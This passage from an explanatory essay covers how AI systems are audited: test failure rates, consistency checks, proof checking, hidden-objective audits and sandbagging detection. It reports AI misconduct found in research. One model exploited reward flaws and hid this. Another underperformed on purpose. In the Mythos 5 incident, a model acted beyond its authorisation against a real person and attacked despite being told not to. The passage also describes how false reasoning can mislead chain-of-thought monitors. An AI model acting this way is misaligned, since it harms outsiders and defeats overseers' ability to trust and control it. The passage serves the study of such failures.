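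The hospital did its sum correctly. An overall failure rate is an average across kinds of case:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w is the share of cases of a given kind and f is how often the program fails on that kind. Testing puts a limit on the total failure rate for the mix of cases in the tests. We learn very little from it about any one f, because the program could fail every time on a kind of case that makes up less than 0.03% of the tests and still stay within the limit. An opponent can then make that kind of case as common as they like, as the program that beat KataGo did with rings of stones.

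Searching more records doesn't necessarily help if the failures are in records outside the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that this search had missed, which the company found only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first scan, though it still depends on the software selecting the right transcripts and on Claude recognising the problems in them.

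### Catching a contradiction

With a superhuman system, an auditor may not be able to tell which results are failures. During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that if an expert prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the expert misjudged the position. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added that the program seemed to play many moves that only looked stupid to people and a few that really were stupid. A person watching the game has no obvious way to tell the two kinds apart.

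But an auditor can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this on the chess program Leela. One of their checks swaps the colours of all the pieces and flips the board, so that Black faces exactly the situation that White faced before. The player to move must have the same chances in both positions. If v is the true chance of winning, and the program estimates it as v₁ in one position and v₂ in the other, then:

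|v₁ − v| + |v₂ − v| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|

Suppose the estimates are 0.9 and 0.3. The two errors must add up to at least 0.6, so at least one estimate is wrong by 0.3 or more. The auditor can work this out without being good at chess, but doesn't know which estimate it is.

Fluri and colleagues found that Leela sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also looked for contradictory answers in tasks where the right answer is unknown for other reasons. In one case, a language model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

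Paleka and other colleagues extended the method to forecasting in 2024. A model might give each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. Someone could sell it a 60p bet on each party, with each bet paying £1 if that party wins. They would collect £1.20 and pay out at most £1. The guaranteed profit of 20p measures the size of the contradiction. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. A consistency check can therefore give some early evidence about forecasts whose outcomes won't be known for years.

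Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. If a program gave every chess position a 50% chance of winning, its estimates would be consistent but mostly wrong. KataGo might well misjudge a ring of stones and its mirror image in the same way, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Following its estimates through games to the final results would be a better check, because if its 99% estimates are accurate, it should lose only about one in a hundred of those games. But someone would first have to play a game with a ring in it, so the auditor would still need to choose the right cases. And if developers trained a model to pass these checks, it might learn to make mistakes that are consistent with one another.

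### Checking a proof

Mathematicians can avoid choosing cases, because a proof covers them all. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. No person could have followed all their work, but nobody had to, because a computer checked the finished proof.

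A program that checks proofs typically relies on a small core that implements a short list of logical rules. The program accepts a line only if one of those rules derives it from definitions, axioms or previously accepted lines. A line an agent reached by luck after a million failures has to pass the same test as one a mathematician reached by insight. If the core works properly, a mistake made during the search can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

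People still have to read the statement, since the checker can't verify that it expresses what they meant to ask. OpenAI's theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released another computer-checkable proof, which shows that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. Both theorems are true, but someone asking what a fluid can do by itself needs the second.

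No comparable proof is available for most strategies. In Go, the claim that a move wins against every possible reply is exact, but for most positions a proof would have to cover far more lines of play than any computer could examine. In medicine, nobody can even state the claim, because it would need an exact definition of a good outcome and an accurate model of how every patient's body responds to treatment. Bastani's group could prove that their Pong program never loses because their version of Pong had only a few exact rules. A hospital might similarly obtain a useful proof that a program never recommends more than a certain dose, although a dose within that limit could still be wrong for the patient.

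Checking a proof also shows only whether the proof is correct. It doesn't show what else the agents did during those 88 hours, such as whether they used computers without permission. That may be acceptable for a theorem, but an agent that runs a company's computer systems doesn't produce a finished product that someone could check instead of its conduct.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that someone else had put into a model. They trained a language model on material describing invented flaws in the reward models that score AI systems' answers, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws even when that made its answers worse for the user, and further training taught it not to reveal what it was doing.

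Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour and examined the network with sparse autoencoders, which split its internal activity into features like those in Anthropic's attribution graphs. The features could suggest what to look for, and the training data could then confirm it. But the exercise can't show how much the internal methods added, because the team that failed lacked both the weights and the data. Searching the data was also unusually useful because it contained plain descriptions of the flaws. If a model picked up an objective by trial and error, its training data might contain no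 such descriptions.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) separated the tools more carefully. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which made 56 models in all. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

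| What the auditor could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many opening passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool in the comparison needed no access to the network's internals. A helper model wrote varied opening passages, and the audited model continued them as ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant. These continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned to hide.

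Internal tools helped with some models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the less effective training against confessing, five internal tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made hardly any difference with models trained on example conversations. With the more effective training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made the auditor do worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that part of the problem was the auditor, which sometimes did not use a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw a conclusion from good evidence. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

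These success rates let us estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has one, and an audit detects 58% of those models with no false alarms. Among 1,000 models, the audit misses 42 of the 100 with a hidden behaviour and passes all 900 without one. A model that passes therefore has a 42 in 942 chance of having a hidden behaviour, or about 4.5%, compared with 10% before the audit. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the auditor in this study knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

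A real auditor has to allow for models that are not misbehaving. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an exercise that included such models, comparing ten ways to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared a group of models, only some of which had learned to underperform. A second team could not reliably tell which ones.

### When a model's answers and its conduct disagree

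Another consistency check is to ask a model what it should do and compare the answer with what it does. An accident in July 2026 gave researchers a reason to run this check. AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real harm resulted.

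*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, replays that case. The original model had referred to the person it was targeting as part of the simulation, and the researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped it. They took the model's summary of its own progress from just before a key step and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had no part in the test. With each version, they let the model carry on, with every action simulated, and separately asked it about the situation.

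It took about four additions before most of the model's answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. Yet the model continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Still, anyone who only interviewed these models would have been misled about what they would do.

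Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, in which its goal of finishing the task shaped how it interpreted the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the person was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the researchers knew the person was real, and a bad argument is easier to notice when its conclusion is false. They also suggested that the model's training about harm had carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this because they had no details of the training.

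Reading the chain of thought was essential to the investigation, but it might not have prevented the attack. A false justification in a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. According to the report, this is why Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

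The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this conduct was. Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver an attack in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The later models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests, or both. More such trials would lower the statistical upper limit on their failure rate in tests, but wouldn't show what the models do when they believe nobody is testing them.
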